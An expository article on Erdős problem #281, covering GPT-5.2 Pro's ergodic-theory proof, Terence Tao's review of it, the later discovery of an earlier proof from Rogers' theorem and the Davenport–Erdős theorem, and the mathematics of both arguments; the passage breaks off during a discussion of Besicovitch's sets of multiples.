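# GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of Erdős problem #281 and the earlier proof in the literature

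## What does Erdős problem #281 ask, and what happened to it in January 2026?

Erdős problem #281 is a number theory question about covering the integers with repeating patterns. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham published it in 1980. In January 2026 Neel Somani gave the question to GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI language model, which returned a correct proof that the answer is yes. The mathematician Terence Tao checked the proof and at first counted it as a new solution to an open problem. Within about a day, a commenter on a website about Erdős's problems pointed out that the answer follows from combining two older theorems, one from 1936 and one in a 1966 book.

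### Classes, uncovered sets and density

A congruence class a (mod n) consists of all integers that leave the same remainder as a when divided by n, which is called the modulus. For instance, the class 1 (mod 4) includes −7, −3, 1, 5 and 9. Each modulus n has n classes, and every integer lies in exactly one of them.

If we choose one class for each of several moduli, the uncovered set is the set of integers that lie in none of the chosen classes. For example, with the choices 0 (mod 2) and 1 (mod 3), the pattern repeats every six integers. Among the integers from 0 to 5, the first class contains 0, 2 and 4, and the second contains 1 and 4. The uncovered set therefore consists of the integers that leave remainder 3 or 5 when divided by 6.

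Natural density measures how large such a set is. It is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of the integers from 1 to N that belong to the set, if that limit exists. The even numbers have density 1/2, and the uncovered set just described has density 2/6, or 1/3. An infinite set can have density 0. The perfect squares do, because only about √N of them lie below N.

With finitely many classes, the uncovered set always has a density, because its pattern repeats. With infinitely many, the pattern may never repeat, and the uncovered share of the integers up to N can keep rising and falling without approaching a limit. Mathematicians then use the upper density, the largest value that the share keeps coming arbitrarily close to as N grows (its limit superior). The upper density always exists, and a set has density 0 exactly when its upper density is 0.

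The choice of classes can greatly affect what proportion of the integers is left uncovered. With the moduli 2 and 4, for example, the classes 0 (mod 2) and 0 (mod 4) leave half of the integers uncovered, because every multiple of 4 is already even. If the second class is 1 (mod 4) instead, only the class 3 (mod 4) is left, which is a quarter of the integers.

### The question

Erdős problem #281 concerns an infinite list of moduli 2 ≤ n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < …, with one congruence class chosen for each modulus. The list is assumed to have the property that, whichever classes are chosen, the set of integers they leave uncovered has density 0. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for every ε > 0, there must then be a single k such that the classes for the first k moduli leave uncovered a set of density less than ε, whichever classes are chosen.

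In symbols, let a = (a₁, a₂, a₃, …) stand for one infinite choice of classes. Let U(a) be the set that all of the classes together leave uncovered, let Uₖ(a) be the set that the first k of them leave uncovered, and let d stand for density. The problem asks whether the first of these statements implies the second:

- Hypothesis: for every a, d(U(a)) = 0.
- Conclusion: for every ε > 0 there is a k such that, for every a, d(Uₖ(a)) < ε.

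The difficulty lies in the order of "every" and "there is". The hypothesis concerns each infinite choice of classes separately, but the conclusion requires a single k, depending only on ε and the list of moduli, that works for every choice.

The hypothesis could fail to imply the conclusion in two ways, and the first can happen within a single choice of classes. Let the moduli be 4, 16, 64 and the later powers of 4. List the integers as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, … and let the nth class contain the nth integer in the list. Every integer is then in some class, so the uncovered set is empty and has density 0. Yet the first k classes together contain at most 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 of the integers, so the density of Uₖ(a) never falls below 2/3.

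This list does not refute the conjecture, because it does not satisfy the hypothesis. If class 0 is chosen every time, three quarters of the integers stay uncovered, since multiples of 16 or 64 are already multiples of 4. But the example shows that a proof must use the hypothesis for other choices even to control the finite stages of a single choice.

The second obstacle is that even if the densities of Uₖ(a) shrink to 0 for each choice a, they might shrink at different speeds. One choice might need ten moduli to get below ε and another ten thousand. Because there are infinitely many choices, there might be no largest number among these, in which case no single k would work for every choice.

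The reverse implication is easy to prove. If the conclusion holds, then for any infinite choice a and any ε > 0, there is a k for which Uₖ(a) has density below ε. Further classes can only remove integers, so U(a) lies inside Uₖ(a) and its upper density is also below ε. This is true for every ε > 0, so U(a) has density 0. A positive answer to #281 therefore makes the two statements equivalent.

The hypothesis also implies that the sum 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + … is infinite. Suppose it were finite. The nᵢ classes modulo nᵢ partition the integers still uncovered, so at least one class contains at most 1/nᵢ of them. Choosing such a class for each of the first m moduli in turn leaves a density of at least (1 − 1/n₁)(1 − 1/n₂)…(1 − 1/nₘ) uncovered. Because the sum of reciprocals is finite, these products stay above some fixed positive number P, however large m is. For every later modulus, choose class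 0. At most N/nᵢ of the integers from 1 to N are multiples of nᵢ, so the later classes together remove at most a share 1/nₘ₊₁ + 1/nₘ₊₂ + …, which is smaller than P once m is large enough. The integers left uncovered then have positive upper density, which contradicts the hypothesis.

An infinite sum is not enough, though. The reciprocals of the even numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, … add up to infinity, but choosing class 0 for each of these moduli leaves all the odd numbers uncovered.

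### An example with the primes

Let the moduli be the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. Here the choice of classes makes no difference to the densities. By the Chinese remainder theorem, when moduli share no common factor, every combination of remainders occurs exactly once in each block of integers whose length is the product of the moduli. Each new prime p therefore removes exactly 1/p of what is still uncovered, whichever of its classes one picks. After k primes the uncovered density is

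(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/5)…(1 − 1/pₖ),

where pₖ is the k-th prime. The first values are 1/2, 1/3, 4/15, 8/35 and 16/77. Because the reciprocals of the primes add up to infinity, a fact that goes back to Leonhard Euler, these products shrink to 0. The primes satisfy the hypothesis and the conclusion together, and k depends on ε alone.

The primes up to about 274 are enough to bring the density below 0.1. This estimate comes from Mertens' theorem, a nineteenth-century result. By the theorem, the product of the factors for all primes up to x is close to 0.5615 divided by the natural logarithm of x, and setting this equal to 0.1 gives x ≈ 274. The exact product falls below 0.1 at a slightly smaller x.

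| Number of primes | Largest prime | Uncovered density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 |
| 3 | 5 | 4/15 ≈ 0.267 |
| 4 | 7 | 8/35 ≈ 0.229 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.158 |
| 25 | 97 | 0.120 |
| 54 | 251 | 0.1004 |
| 55 | 257 | 0.09996 |

So 55 is the smallest k that works for ε = 0.1. The density then falls very slowly. By the same estimate, reaching 0.05 takes the primes up to about 75,000, and reaching 0.01 takes the primes up to about 2.4 × 10²⁴. This is consistent with the conclusion, which only requires that some k exists.

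The same calculation works for any list of moduli in which no two share a factor, so an infinite sum of reciprocals is enough for both statements in that case. The problem is harder when moduli share factors, as 2 and 4 do, because the uncovered density then depends on which classes are chosen, and a proof has to handle infinitely many choices at once.

### The 1980 list and the website

Problem #281 comes from Erdős and Graham's (1980) survey *Old and new problems and results in combinatorial number theory*, which has a chapter on covering congruences, the subject of #281. In a paper drawn from another chapter, Erdős and Graham told readers to expect almost no proofs, though they tried to give exact references, and said they kept mostly to problems they had worked on themselves.

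The number 281 comes from erdosproblems.com, a website that Thomas Bloom, a number theorist now at the University of Manchester, launched in 2023, long after Erdős posed the question. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom had found it hard to keep track of which of Erdős's problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. Where Erdős had stated a problem unclearly, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. In August 2025 he added a comment section, and a community of professionals and amateurs formed around the site. In August 2026 the list still had 652 open problems, and in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 of them as a test for AI systems.

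Tao, a UCLA professor and Fields Medalist, became one of the most active commenters. He also started a public wiki page that classifies AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", as The Decoder quoted from that page, and mathematicians have never seriously studied many of the easier ones.

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of problem #333 on the site. He and Liam Price had obtained it from a language model, and he believed it was the first time such a model had solved an open Erdős problem on its own. A few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine, another user found that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder. On 4 January 2026, he and Price had a solution to problem #728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

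Somani worked the same way. About a week before #281, he had prompted GPT-5.2 Pro, then OpenAI's most capable model, to prove problem #397, which asks whether a certain equation between central binomial coefficients has infinitely many solutions. eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* reports that a tool called Aristotle then rewrote the proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and that Tao accepted the result.

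### From "most unambiguous" to an old result

According to Okonkwo's *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture*, Somani submitted #281 to the model on 17 January 2026. The model worked for about 41 minutes and produced an argument from ergodic theory, the branch of mathematics that studies long-run averages. Somani announced the result on the social network X. The post's ID gives its time as 01:17 UTC on 18 January, which was still the evening of the 17th in the United States.

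Tao checked the argument by translating it from ergodic theory into combinatorial language and rederiving it, and it held. Okonkwo reports that Tao was less impressed by the method than by the absence of mistakes in exchanging limits or in the order of quantifiers, which he expected earlier models to have made. A careless proof of #281 would fail at those steps, when passing from finite stages to an infinite choice and from each choice to all of them.

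Tao listed the proof in the wiki's section for AI solutions without a known precedent and called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" so far. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, repeated the phrase on X. Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Solves Open Erdős Problem #281* (2026), time-stamped 4:03 a.m. on 18 January, also quoted it and stated that no human had solved the problem before.

On the forum thread for #281, the user KoishiChan brought up a little-known theorem of C. A. Rogers, which reduces the problem to a question about multiples of the moduli. Tao followed the references and found that Harold Davenport and Erdős had answered that question in a 1936 paper. He moved #281 to the wiki's section for AI proofs of results that turn out to have an earlier solution in the literature, adding that the new proof was still "rather different" from the old one. Both the comment and the move were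 made by 19 January.

Tao also wrote to the French number theorist Gérald Tenenbaum, who agreed that the two theorems together immediately settle the problem. On 19 January Tao published a blog post titled *Rogers' theorem on sieving*, in which he credited Somani with the AI query and KoishiChan with finding the proof from the two older theorems. Most of the post is about Rogers' theorem, which Tao had not known before KoishiChan's comment.

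Some press coverage did not fully reflect the correction. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported Tao's first verdict in the present tense, alongside his later remark about the difference between the proofs. It mentioned only that earlier proofs "may have influenced the model's answer".

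## How does GPT-5.2 Pro's proof work?

GPT-5.2 Pro's proof moves the problem from the ordinary integers to a larger number system, the profinite integers, where size behaves better than density. There it shows that the uncovered part shrinks to size 0 for every choice of classes. A compactness argument then produces one k that works for all choices. The proof uses the profinite integers because a shorter argument that uses only densities of ordinary integers is wrong.

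### A shortcut that fails

A user of the forum Hacker News gave the same prompt to DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, which answered in much less than the 41 minutes GPT-5.2 Pro took. DeepSeek first supposed that the conclusion of #281 is false. Then there is some ε > 0 such that, for every k, at least one choice of classes leaves a density of ε or more uncovered after k moduli. Because each modulus has only finitely many classes, DeepSeek correctly derived a single infinite choice a with d(Uₖ(a)) ≥ ε for every k. Because the sets Uₖ(a) shrink towards U(a), it then took the density of U(a) to be the limit of their densities, and hence at least ε, which would contradict the hypothesis.

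The example with powers of 4 from the previous section shows that the last inference is false. There the jth class, modulo 4ʲ, contains the jth integer in the list 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, …, so U(a) is empty. But the uncovered densities are 3/4, 11/16, 43/64, 171/256, 683/1024, …, converging to about 0.667.

Another user replied with a counterexample of the same kind. Stage n removes every integer whose remainder on division by 6ⁿ is less than 2ⁿ. This is a share (1/3)ⁿ of the integers, so the shares for all the stages add up to 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. Yet every non-negative integer m has been removed by the time 2ⁿ is larger than m.

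The mistake is easy to overlook. The user who posted DeepSeek's answer had Opus, a model from Anthropic, compare it with GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, and Opus wrongly found the two equivalent. But there is a quick way to see that the DeepSeek argument must be missing something: it applies the hypothesis only to the one choice a, and the example of the powers of 4 already showed that this is not enough.

### Size in the profinite integers

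A profinite integer x is a consistent choice of one remainder for every modulus. For example, if x has remainder 7 modulo 12, it must have remainder 3 modulo 4 and 1 modulo 6. Every ordinary integer gives such a choice, but there are many others. One of them has remainder 1 modulo every power of 2 and 0 modulo every odd number, and the Chinese remainder theorem determines its remainders for all other moduli. No ordinary integer has these remainders, because only 0 is divisible by every odd number, and 0 is even. We add two profinite integers by adding their remainders for each modulus.

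Two profinite integers are close if they have the same remainders for all moduli up to some large bound. In this sense of closeness, the profinite integers are compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of them has a convergent subsequence. The notes *The profinite completion of the integers, the p-adic integers, and Prüfer p-groups* prove that the ordinary integers are also dense among them. This holds because, for any profinite integer x and finitely many moduli with a common multiple M, the remainder of x modulo M is an ordinary integer that has the same remainder as x for each of those moduli.

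Haar measure, written μ, is the probability measure on the profinite integers that stays the same under every shift. Adding 1 carries each congruence class modulo m onto the next, so all m classes have the same measure, 1/m. A single profinite integer lies in a class of measure 1/m for every m, so it has measure 0. The set of ordinary integers is countable, so it also has measure 0. A set of profinite integers can therefore have measure 1 without containing any ordinary integers.

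Let Vₖ(a) be the set of profinite integers that lie in none of the first k chosen classes. Whether x belongs to Vₖ(a) depends only on its remainder modulo M, the least common multiple of n₁, …, nₖ. If r of the M possible remainders avoid all k classes, then Vₖ(a) has measure r/M and the ordinary uncovered set Uₖ(a) has density r/M. For the classes 0 (mod 2) and 1 (mod 3), the surviving remainders modulo 6 are 3 and 5, so the measure and density are both 1/3. The set Vₖ(a) is also clopen, meaning both closed and open, because two profinite integers that are close enough are either both in it or both outside it.

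Let V(a) be the set of profinite integers that lie in none of the infinitely many classes. A measure is countably additive: if we cut a set into countably many pieces, the measures of the pieces add up to the measure of the whole. It follows that

μ(V(a)) = lim μ(Vₖ(a)) = lim d(Uₖ(a)).

This is the equation that DeepSeek's answer needed, but with V(a) in place of U(a). Density is not countably additive, since each integer has density 0 but the set of all integers has density 1. In the example with powers of 4, V(a) has measure about 0.667 but contains no ordinary integers.

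### Shifting the classes

The proof now has to show that, under the hypothesis of #281, V(a) has measure 0 for every choice a. Suppose instead that μ(V(a)) = δ > 0 for some a. V(a) may contain no ordinary integers, so we look for a contradiction by starting from some other profinite integer x and asking which of x + 1, x + 2, x + 3, … belong to V(a).

The number x + n belongs to V(a) exactly when it avoids the class aᵢ (mod nᵢ) for every i, or equivalently, when n avoids the class aᵢ − x (mod nᵢ) for every i, where x stands for its remainder modulo nᵢ. So the integers n for which x + n is in V(a) form the uncovered set U(a − x), where a − x denotes the choice of classes aᵢ − x (mod nᵢ). This choice has one class for each of the same moduli, and the hypothesis applies to every such choice, so U(a − x) has density 0 for every x.

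An averaging argument shows that this is impossible. Let A(N, x) be the fraction of the numbers x + 1, …, x + N that lie in V(a), and average it over all profinite x using Haar measure. For a fixed n, the set of x with x + n in V(a) is a shifted copy of V(a), so its measure is δ. The average of A(N, x) over x is therefore δ for every N. If A(N, x) tended to 0 for each x, its average would also tend to 0, because its values all lie between 0 and 1. This contradicts the average being δ for every N.

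The reverse form of Fatou's lemma, a standard result about limits and integrals, gives slightly more information. For functions with values between 0 and 1,

∫ lim sup A(N, x) dμ ≥ lim sup ∫ A(N, x) dμ = δ,

where the integrals are averages over x. The limit superior of A(N, x) is the upper density of U(a − x). Since its average is at least δ, there is at least one x for which U(a − x) has upper density δ or more.

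GPT-5.2 Pro used a stronger theorem at this point, George Birkhoff's pointwise ergodic theorem. It applies to a transformation that preserves a measure and is ergodic, meaning that any set the transformation maps onto itself has measure 0 or 1. For almost every starting point (all points outside a set of measure 0), the fraction of steps that land in a given set converges to the measure of that set as the transformation is repeated. Here the transformation is x → x + 1, which preserves Haar measure by definition.

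Adding 1 is also ergodic, meaning that any measurable set E it carries onto itself has measure 0 or 1. For every m, adding 1 carries each class modulo m onto the next, so such a set E takes up the same proportion of every class, namely μ(E). The same is true of any finite union U of classes, so μ(E ∩ U) = μ(E)μ(U). We can choose U to approximate E as closely as we like, which gives μ(E) = μ(E)², so μ(E) must be 0 or 1.

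Birkhoff's theorem then implies that A(N, x) converges to δ for almost every x, so the uncovered set has natural density δ for almost every shift of the original choice. This is much more than the proof needs, because a single x whose uncovered set has positive upper density gives a contradiction, and averaging already shows that such an x exists.

The powers of 4 show what a shift does. Shifting by an ordinary integer only slides the uncovered set along the number line, so an empty set stays empty. We instead shift by the profinite integer x = 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + …, whose remainders modulo 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1024 are 1, 5, 21, 85 and 341. (Its remainders modulo odd numbers have no effect here, so we can set them to 0.) Subtracting x from the original classes gives the following new ones.

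| Modulus | Original class | Remainder of x | Shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 64 | 63 | 21 | 42 |
| 256 | 2 | 85 | 173 |
| 1024 | 1022 | 341 | 681 |

The original classes cover every integer because each one contains a particular small integer, such as 2 for the modulus 256 or −2 for the modulus 1024. After the shift, the first positive member of each class is roughly two thirds of its modulus, so a class with a huge modulus contains no small positive integers. The shifted classes leave 68 of the integers from 1 to 100 uncovered, and 668 of the integers from 1 to 1000. The uncovered set has density about 0.667, as we expected from the finite stages.

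The shift therefore gives another choice of classes, besides taking class 0 for every modulus, for which the powers of 4 fail the hypothesis of #281. If a list of moduli satisfies the hypothesis, no such choice exists, so μ(V(a)) must be 0 for every a.

Okonkwo reports that Tao called this a variant of the Furstenberg correspondence principle that relies more heavily than usual on Birkhoff's theorem. Hillel Furstenberg introduced the principle to give a new proof of Szemerédi's theorem, which states that any set of integers with positive upper density contains arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions. Tao (2006), in *The ergodic and combinatorial approaches to Szemerédi's theorem*, counts four types of argument that prove the theorem in full. Furstenberg's argument builds a measure-preserving system from a set of integers. The proof of #281 already has a system to start with, and has to get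 from a set of positive measure back to a set of ordinary integers with positive density. Birkhoff's theorem suits this step because it describes what happens along the sequence x + 1, x + 2, x + 3, … from an individual starting point x.

### One k for every choice

We now know that d(Uₖ(a)) tends to 0 for each choice a, but the speed could depend on a. This is the second obstacle described earlier, and Dini's theorem removes it. By this theorem, if continuous functions on a compact space decrease at every point to a continuous limit, then they converge uniformly, meaning that for every ε > 0, a single k brings all the values within ε of the limit.

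The space consists of all infinite choices a = (a₁, a₂, a₃, …), and two choices are close if they agree on a long initial run of entries. It is compact because each modulus has only finitely many classes. The function that takes a to d(Uₖ(a)) is continuous because it depends only on the first k entries. As k grows, its values never increase, because further classes only remove integers, and they tend to 0 for every a. Dini's theorem therefore shows that the convergence is uniform, which is what Erdős and Graham asked for.

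We can also prove this directly. Suppose that for some ε no k works. Then for every k, some choice of classes leaves a density of at least ε uncovered after k moduli. Call such a choice bad at stage k. There are only n₁ possible first classes, so infinitely many of these bad choices have the same first class. Among those, infinitely many have the same second class, and so on, which gives one infinite choice a. For any k, the first k entries of a agree with those of a choice that is bad at some later stage. That choice leaves at least as much uncovered after k moduli as it does at the later stage, so d(Uₖ(a)) ≥ ε. This holds for every k, which contradicts what we just showed, that these densities tend to 0.

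Compactness is essential. The functions t, t², t³, … decrease to 0 at every point of the interval 0 ≤ t < 1, but each of them exceeds 1/2 when t is close enough to 1. The interval is not compact because its right endpoint is missing, and the points where the powers shrink slowly lie close to that endpoint. The choices of congruence classes form a compact space, which has no missing limit points of this kind.

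DeepSeek's answer got this last step right, finding a choice a for which every finite stage leaves at least ε uncovered. The proof becomes correct if we replace DeepSeek's claim about the density of U(a) with the shift argument. V(a) has measure at least ε, so for some x the choice a − x leaves an uncovered set of upper density at least ε, which contradicts the hypothesis.

Both versions show that a list of moduli without a suitable k would contradict the hypothesis, but neither gives a way to calculate k from ε and the moduli. When the moduli are the primes, we can calculate that ε = 0.1 requires 55 of them, but only because the choice of classes makes no difference in that case.

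### Tao's version with a maximal inequality

Okonkwo reports that Tao replaced Birkhoff's theorem with the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality when he translated the proof into combinatorial language. Roughly speaking, this inequality limits the number of places from which a sparse set can look dense. Tao's *Lecture Notes 3 for 247A* introduces it through averages of a function over balls in Euclidean space. For problems with a linear flavour, Krause writes, "the discrete theory essentially mirrors the continuous theory". In the discrete version, the balls become runs of consecutive integers.

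The version relevant to #281 concerns a periodic set E of integers with density η. Call an integer t crowded if, for at least one N, more than a fraction λ of the numbers t + 1, …, t + N belong to E. By the inequality, the crowded integers have density at most η/λ.

We go through the crowded integers from left to right. For the first one, t, we choose a run t + 1, …, t + N in which E has a share above λ. We then move to the next crowded integer that is at least t + N, choose a run for it, and repeat. The runs don't overlap. Each run of length N accounts for at most N crowded integers and contains more than λN members of E, so there are at most 1/λ times as many crowded integers as members of E. Because E is periodic, finitely many run lengths are enough, so the last run can extend past the end of a long stretch of integers by only a bounded amount, which doesn't affect the density.

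The inequality can replace Birkhoff's theorem as follows. Suppose again that some choice a has d(Uₖ(a)) ≥ ε for every k. These densities decrease, so they converge, and we can fix a k after which they fall by less than ε/4 in total. For any K > k, let E be the set of integers that classes k + 1 through K remove from Uₖ(a). E has density less than ε/4, so the inequality with λ = ε/2 shows that fewer than half of all integers are crowded.

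Pick an integer t that is not crowded and renumber the integers so that t becomes 0. This changes each class aᵢ to aᵢ − t. For every N, at most εN/2 of the numbers 1, …, N now lie outside the first k classes but in one of the classes from k + 1 to K.

The right t may be different for each K. But we can fix the class modulo n₁, then the class modulo n₂ and so on, as before, to get a single infinite choice b for which the bound of ε/2 holds however many later classes we include. The first k classes of b leave a density of at least ε uncovered, and all the later ones together remove at most a share ε/2 of any run 1, …, N. So the share of every long run that b leaves uncovered is at least close to ε/2, which contradicts the hypothesis.

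This argument doesn't use Haar measure or profinite integers. It also shows more concretely why the original choice in the example with powers of 4 is so unusual. If we count from 0, the later classes appear to cover everything, although their total density is small. By the inequality, this doesn't happen if we start counting from most other integers.

Ergodic theorems and maximal inequalities are often interchangeable in this way. *Bourgain's polynomial ergodic theorem*, by Morrison, outlines a proof of a much harder theorem. The proof begins by reducing the ergodic statement to a maximal inequality on the integers.

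### Checking the proof

Tao praised the proof for avoiding errors with limits and quantifiers, which several steps could have introduced. The proof takes the limit of the finite stages inside a measure, which is valid, unlike taking it inside a density. It then exchanges a limit in N with an average over x, which requires either a bound on the functions or a theorem such as Birkhoff's. Finally, it goes from a k for each choice to a single k for all choices, which requires compactness. DeepSeek's answer handled the compactness step correctly but failed at the limit of the finite stages.

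Somani had doubts about the third step. According to Okonkwo, other people ran further checks with language models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rated the proof correct. One researcher ran the argument through GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly, and the model flagged a single gap and suggested avoiding it with Fatou's lemma. Tao objected that this applied the lemma in the wrong direction, a mistake he knew well because he had just taught graduate measure theory.

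In its usual form, Fatou's lemma says that for non-negative functions, the average of the limit inferior is at most the limit inferior of the averages. Applied directly to A(N, x), it shows that the lower density of U(a − x) is at most δ on average. This upper bound doesn't help, because the proof needs some uncovered set to be large. The limit inferior and limit superior can also differ widely. For example, a sequence of functions can alternate between being 1 on the left half of a space and 0 on the right, and being 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Every function has average 1/2, but the limit inferior is 0 everywhere and the limit superior is 1 everywhere.

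Further checking resolved the objection. Okonkwo reports that the suggested argument applies the lemma to the complement, which reverses the inequality. Here the complement corresponds to 1 − A(N, x), the share of the numbers from 1 to N that the shifted classes cover. Its average is 1 − δ for every N, so by Fatou's lemma its limit inferior is at most 1 − δ on average. The limit inferior of the covered share is 1 minus the limit superior of the uncovered share, so the upper density of U(a − x) is at least δ on average, as required.

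There is also a Lean version of the proof, made with Aristotle and Gemini. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* describes how Aristotle had already translated GPT-5.2 Pro's solution of #728 into Lean. A formal proof of #281 is a good test of the delicate steps, because Lean accepts an exchange of limits only with a theorem that permits it and a proof that the theorem's conditions hold. Morrison notes that Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already contains Birkhoff's theorem, the main ergodic ingredient. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the question that Erdős and Graham asked. Someone has to read the statement and make sure, above all, that "there is a k" comes before "for every choice of classes".

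## How do the older theorems solve the problem?

The literature proof of #281 works only with the ordinary integers, and it needs the hypothesis for only one choice of classes, class 0 for every modulus. By Rogers' theorem, no other choice leaves a larger density uncovered after k moduli. By the hypothesis, the integers that this choice leaves uncovered after all the moduli have density 0, so by the Davenport–Erdős theorem the density it leaves uncovered after k moduli tends to 0 as k grows.

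### Rogers' theorem

Rogers' theorem is about a finite list of moduli n₁, …, nₖ. Among all the ways of choosing one class for each modulus, taking class 0 every time leaves the largest density uncovered. Writing 0 for the choice (0, 0, 0, …), we have

d(Uₖ(a)) ≤ d(Uₖ(0)) for every a.

*Sieving by Large Integers and Covering Systems of Congruences* (Filaseta, Ford and colleagues, 2007) states the theorem in this form and credits it to Rogers.

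With the moduli 4 and 6, the pattern of covered integers repeats every 12. Among the integers from 0 to 11, the class 0 (mod 4) contains 0, 4 and 8, and the class 0 (mod 6) contains 0 and 6. Both contain 0, so together they cover four of the twelve integers and leave a density of 2/3 uncovered. If we replace 0 (mod 6) with 1 (mod 6), which contains 1 and 7, the classes no longer overlap. They then cover five of the twelve integers and leave a density of 7/12 uncovered.

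The theorem is easy to prove for two moduli. Each class covers a fixed proportion of the integers, so only the overlap can vary. Two classes either have no integer in common or share exactly one class modulo the least common multiple of the moduli. If both are the class of 0, they share the integer 0, so their overlap is as large as possible. Kucheriaviy gives the same argument for pairs of subgroups in *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings* (2026).

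This reasoning is not enough for three moduli. The covered density is now the sum of the three classes' densities, minus the overlaps of pairs, plus the overlap of all three. Choosing class 0 for every modulus makes all these overlaps as large as possible, but larger pair overlaps lower the covered density while a larger triple overlap raises it. For example, the classes 1 (mod 2), 1 (mod 3) and 2 (mod 6) leave only the multiples of 6 uncovered, a density of 1/6. Switching to class 0 for all three moduli raises the pair overlaps by a total of 2/6 and the triple overlap by 1/6, so the uncovered density rises to 1/3. The increase in the pair overlaps is larger here, but the formula alone doesn't show that this always happens. In some other groups it doesn't, so a proof has to use something particular to the integers.

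### Moving the classes to 0 one prime at a time

Let Q be the least common multiple of the moduli. Whether an integer is covered depends only on its remainder modulo Q, so we can count covered remainders instead of measuring densities. The remainders modulo Q form a finite cyclic group under addition. The multiples of each modulus form a subgroup, and the other residue classes for that modulus are shifted copies of it.

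We now factor Q into powers of different primes. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a remainder modulo Q is equivalent to a list of remainders, one for each prime power, which we can treat as coordinates. For Q = 12, the coordinates are the remainders modulo 4 and modulo 3, and the numbers from 0 to 11 fill a 4-by-3 grid. Each congruence class is given by a separate condition on each coordinate. For example, the class 1 (mod 6) consists of the points with an odd coordinate modulo 4 and coordinate 1 modulo 3.

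For one prime p, let pᵉ be the highest power of p dividing Q. A class with modulus n fixes the p-coordinate modulo pᶠ, where pᶠ is the highest power of p dividing n. In every class, we change this condition to require that the p-coordinate be 0 modulo pᶠ, and leave the conditions on the other coordinates unchanged.

This change can't increase the number of covered points. To check this, we fix all the other coordinates and let the p-coordinate run through its pᵉ values, which gives a line of points in the grid. Some classes miss the line because the fixed coordinates break one of their other conditions. Each remaining class meets the line in a class modulo some power of p, and together these classes cover at least as many points as the largest of them.

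After the change, the same classes meet the line, each in as many points as before. They are now nested, because the multiples of p² are among the multiples of p, the multiples of p³ are among the multiples of p², and so on. Together they cover only the points in the largest class, which is no more points than they covered before. Since this is true on every line, the classes also cover no more of the whole grid than before.

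We then do the same for each remaining prime. At the end, each class consists of the numbers divisible by every prime power in its modulus, so it is class 0. No step increased the covered count, which proves the theorem. The steps for the moduli 4 and 6 are as follows.

| Step | Classes | Covered remainders modulo 12 | Uncovered density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 (mod 4), 1 (mod 6) | 0, 1, 4, 7, 8 | 7/12 |
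| After the prime 2 | 0 (mod 4), 4 (mod 6) | 0, 4, 8, 10 | 2/3 |
| After the prime 3 | 0 (mod 4), 0 (mod 6) | 0, 4, 6, 8 | 2/3 |

The step for the prime 2 replaces "odd, and 1 modulo 3" with "even, and 1 modulo 3", which is the class 4 (mod 6). This class shares the number 4 with 0 (mod 4), so the count of covered numbers drops from five to four. The step for the prime 3 moves the overlap from the number 4 to the number 0, so the count stays at four.

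The splitting into primes is necessary because the subgroups are nested in order of size only within a single prime. For example, the multiples of 2 don't contain the multiples of 3, or vice versa. Kucheriaviy starts from Tao's proof and writes out the count line by line for products of rings.

Class 0 is often far from a typical choice. If we pick the classes at random, each integer avoids the class for nᵢ with probability 1 − 1/nᵢ, so the average uncovered density is (1 − 1/n₁)(1 − 1/n₂)…(1 − 1/nₖ). For 4 and 6 this is 5/8, halfway between 7/12 and 2/3. The gap can be much wider when there are more moduli. Filaseta and colleagues consider all the moduli between N and N¹⁺ᶯ for a small fixed η. Some choice of classes leaves an uncovered density of at most about 1/Nᶯ, which tends to 0 as N grows. But by an early result of Erdős, class 0 leaves nearly everything uncovered if η is small enough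 and N large enough. This gap doesn't matter for #281, because the conclusion has to hold for the worst choice too.

### Why sets of multiples are difficult

When every class is 0, the covered integers are those divisible by at least one modulus. They form a set of multiples, which we call M. Let Mₖ be the multiples of the first k moduli, and let Aₖ be the density of Mₖ. It has a formula, which *Problem #278* on Bloom's website also involves: as *Problem #278* records, R. J. Simpson observed that

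Aₖ = Σ 1/nᵢ − Σ 1/[nᵢ, nⱼ] + Σ 1/[nᵢ, nⱼ, nₗ] − …

is the smallest density that any choice of classes can cover. The sums run over single moduli, pairs, triples and so on, and the square brackets stand for least common multiples.

The densities Aₖ never decrease as k grows and never exceed 1, so they have a limit A. For class 0, the hypothesis of #281 is that M has density 1. Since d(Uₖ(0)) = 1 − Aₖ, we need to show that A = 1. This would be immediate if M always had density A.

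It does when the sum of the reciprocals 1/nᵢ is finite, because the share added by the moduli after the k-th then tends to 0 as k grows. But the hypothesis of #281 makes this sum infinite, as we saw in the first section, so this case never applies. *On the densities of sets of multiples*, by Erdős, Hall and Tenenbaum, reports that mathematicians in the early 1930s conjectured that every set of multiples has a natural density. Abram Besicovitch disproved this in 1934.

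His example uses blocks of consecutive moduli, from T + 1 to 2T. Besicovitch showed that the density of the multiples of such a block comes arbitrarily close to 0 for suitable large T. Erdős notes in *A Generalization of a Theorem of Besicovitch* that he had proved that this density tends to 0 as T grows.

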